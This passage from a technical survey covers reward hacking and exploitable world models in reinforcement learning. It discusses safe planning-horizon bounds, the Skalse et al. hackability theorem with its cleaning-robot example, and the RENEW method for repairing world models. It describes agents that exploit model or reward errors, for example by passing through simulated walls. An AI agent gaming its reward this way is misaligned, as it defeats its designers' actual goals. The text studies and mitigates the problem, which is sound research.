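Deterministic policies are different, because a finite environment has only finitely many of them. If g is the smallest difference in true value between any two policies whose values differ, a model that estimates every policy's value with an error below g/2 cannot reverse the ranking of any pair. But g may be tiny. With 10 states and four actions there are about a million deterministic policies, and if their values all differ and lie between 0 and 10, some pair differs by less than 0.00001.

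*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about finite sets of policies, but its counterexample is harmless because every possible world model ranks the task's three policies correctly. The counterexample shows that a non-trivial model with a different but still safe ranking is not guaranteed to exist, but it does not show that accurate models are dangerous.

### How far ahead a model can be trusted

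The theorem treats a reversal of 0.000001 like a disaster. The paper therefore adds a tolerance, ε. A model is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, reality favours one by more than ε while the model favours the other by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error, measured as total variation distance, over all states and actions. The effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that count. No pair of policies is reversed beyond the tolerance as long as h is at most

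H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For a tolerance of 1 and an error of 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. For an error of 0.0001, the square root is 200 and the safe horizon is 101 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore lets the agent plan only about nine times further ahead. This is partly because the highest possible return rises from 11 to 101 while the tolerance stays at 1, which makes the tolerance stricter in relative terms. If the tolerance rises in proportion, to about 9.2, an error of about 0.001 is enough for a horizon of 101 steps.

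The formula comes from a limit on how far the model can misjudge any one policy:

D = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, D is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. Suppose policy P is better than policy Q by more than ε in reality, but Q is better than P by more than ε under the model. Then the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. They can add up to at most 2D, so no such pair exists when D is at most ε. Setting D equal to ε and solving for h gives H.

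A simple example shows why a longer horizon is not safe in general. A machine earns 1 per step until it breaks, and nothing afterwards. The left lever is safe and the right lever breaks the machine 1% of the time, but the world model swaps the two. At a horizon of 11, always pulling the left lever is worth 11 and always pulling the right one is worth 10, but the model reverses these values. At a horizon of 101, the same mistake means that the model ranks a policy worth 50.5 above one worth 101.

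Within the safe horizon, the real loss can still exceed the tolerance, though the argument above guarantees that it is at most twice the tolerance. Suppose the right lever earns only 0.92 per step and the horizon is again 11. The left lever is then really worth 11 and the right one 9.2, while their values in the model are 10 and 10.1. Because the right lever is ahead by only 0.1 in the model, this pair does not count as exploitable with a tolerance of 1. A policy trained in the model would still choose the right lever and lose 1.8.

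Using the formula also requires knowing δ, the model's worst error anywhere, including in places that no recording covers. If the model assigns probability 1 to even one event that never happens, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 shrinks to two steps.

The limit can also be much too pessimistic. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* tests it on small examples with a horizon of 10, using policies that differ only in how often they choose one of two actions. A model with an error of 0.14 produced no reversals, although the formula allowed reversals of up to 5.6. The damage an error does depends on where it lies as well as on its size. One model with an error of 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66, while a more accurate model, with an error of 0.64, had a largest reversal of 4.35.

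All these results assume finitely many states and actions, which excludes robots with continuous positions. They also show only that a reversed pair exists, and training may never find it.

### From simulators to prediction-error rewards

Most of the agents in earlier sections trained in a game or another environment, and the predictor supplied only their reward. An older theorem applies to some of them. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that, when agents may choose actions at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

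Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, this reward never reverses the owner's preferences, but it can if the robot sometimes chooses at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time is worth 1.5 to the owner on average, but its average reward is only 0.5. A robot that cleans only the attic is worth 1 and has a reward of 1, so it gets more reward even though it is worth less to the owner.

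The theorem requires a reward that depends only on the state and the action, but a prediction error also depends on the next state. Skalse and colleagues therefore average the reward over the possible next states. In the first section's coin example, where the predictor gives heads a probability of 0.7, this average is 0.29. If the predictor is frozen, this average never changes, so it is an ordinary reward.

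The theorem therefore covers the error of any frozen predictor in a finite environment. It also covers VIPER's log-probability reward if the state includes the last few frames given to the predictor. Unless such a reward is constant or ranks policies exactly as the designers would, some policy earns more reward than another while doing worse by the designers' standards. This is true even for a perfect predictor, whose only remaining error is noise. The theorem covers both misspecification and exploitation, so designers cannot use it to predict which will occur.

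With a co-trained predictor, the same action in the same state can earn a reward of 1.0 at first and 0.25 after 20 visits. Because the reward changes, the theorem does not apply. Adding the predictor's parameters to the state makes the reward rule fixed, as SMiRL does with its density model. But the theorem then concerns policies that can respond to those parameters, and most curiosity-driven agents don't observe them. A neural network's weights are also continuous, so the enlarged state space is infinite in principle, though computers make it finite by rounding every number.

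The safe horizon does not carry over to prediction-error rewards because it compares one reward in two versions of the environment, while these agents have a real environment and a questionable reward. A limit for them would use the error in the reward itself. If a frozen predictor gives a reward error of at most η per step, the error in returns over h steps is at most ηh, which is 1.01 for η = 0.01 and h = 101. This error is measured against the reward that a perfect predictor would give, so even this limit covers only exploitation of the predictor's errors.

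A mistaken reward can mislead an agent in more cases than a mistaken world model can. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that if a world model ranks two policies in the wrong order, some mistaken reward in the real environment would do the same, but the converse is false. If an agent earns 1 for pressing a red button and nothing for pressing a blue one in every state, its predictions about what follows make no difference to its return. No world model can therefore mislead it, but a reward that favored the blue button would.

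How much this should worry designers depends on what they count as failure. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. By that definition, a dishwashing robot's reward would be hackable because it undervalues a policy that solves climate change, even though training would never find that policy. They say researchers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. They still recommend using learned rewards only to train policies in a controlled setting, and checking those policies before deployment.

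*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a reward that correlates with the true one is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse than a chosen reference policy. The cleaning robot's incomplete reward would not be hackable if the reference robot cleans one room, because a robot that maximises the reward cleans at least two.

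### Repairing a world model with judgements of realism

*RENEW*, published in July 2026, proposes a practical remedy and shares three of the 2026 theorem's five authors. It starts from the observation that people can often spot an impossible event without knowing how to perform the task. Someone who could not pilot a robot through a maze can still see that the robot should not pass through a wall.

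The method shows a judge two imagined transitions and asks which is more realistic. If the judge were asked which did better, and one simulated robot reached its goal in three steps by cutting through a wall while another took seven steps along the corridor, the judge may choose the first. Training on that answer would reinforce the exploit.

The answers train the world model directly. If the model gives two transitions probabilities p₁ and p₂, the method treats

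p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

as the chance that the judge will call the one with probability p₁ more realistic. Suppose the model gives a robot that walks into a wall a 0.2 probability of stopping and a 0.6 probability of passing through. It then expects the judge to prefer stopping only a quarter of the time. When the judge does prefer it, training raises the probability of stopping relative to that of passing through. Longer sequences work the same way, with the probabilities of their steps multiplied together.

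These comparisons carry little information. When they were chosen at random, world models for four small puzzle games needed about a million labels to match or beat models trained on 1,000 real transitions. RENEW therefore collects more of its labels on states where an ensemble of three models disagrees, in order to correct the predictions there. MOPO-style methods instead steer policies away from such states.

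In the main test of repair, the researchers trained each member of an ensemble of maze models on 500 transitions, then refined the models with 1,600 labels. The table shows the share of transitions that the models predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Maze size | Before repair | Random comparisons | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
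| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

RENEW's lead over random comparisons was smaller in the larger mazes. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 labels on randomly chosen comparisons made the model worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third. The researchers suggest that random comparisons can overwrite what the model already predicts correctly.

RENEW's results were weaker in two control tasks with continuous states, where random comparisons beat it under the settings that worked best overall. In these tasks, the imagined outcomes tend to be so similar that comparing them provides little information, and disagreement between the models is a less reliable sign of error.

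The judge in these experiments was a program rather than a person, and it always chose the imagined transition that was closer to the true one. A designer with access to such a program could train the model directly on the true transitions, and the paper describes learning from this judge as a diluted form of ordinary training. Human judges would sometimes be wrong or unable to decide, especially about small differences in speed or position.

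The experiments also measured the models' accuracy and uncertainty, but not the performance of policies trained inside them. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better policies. In a 10 × 10 maze, a model that predicts 97.2% of transitions correctly may still let the agent pass through a wall, and a policy trained to find the shortest route can exploit that single error. To test whether repairing the models improves the policies, researchers would have to train policies in the models before and after repair and run both in the real maze.
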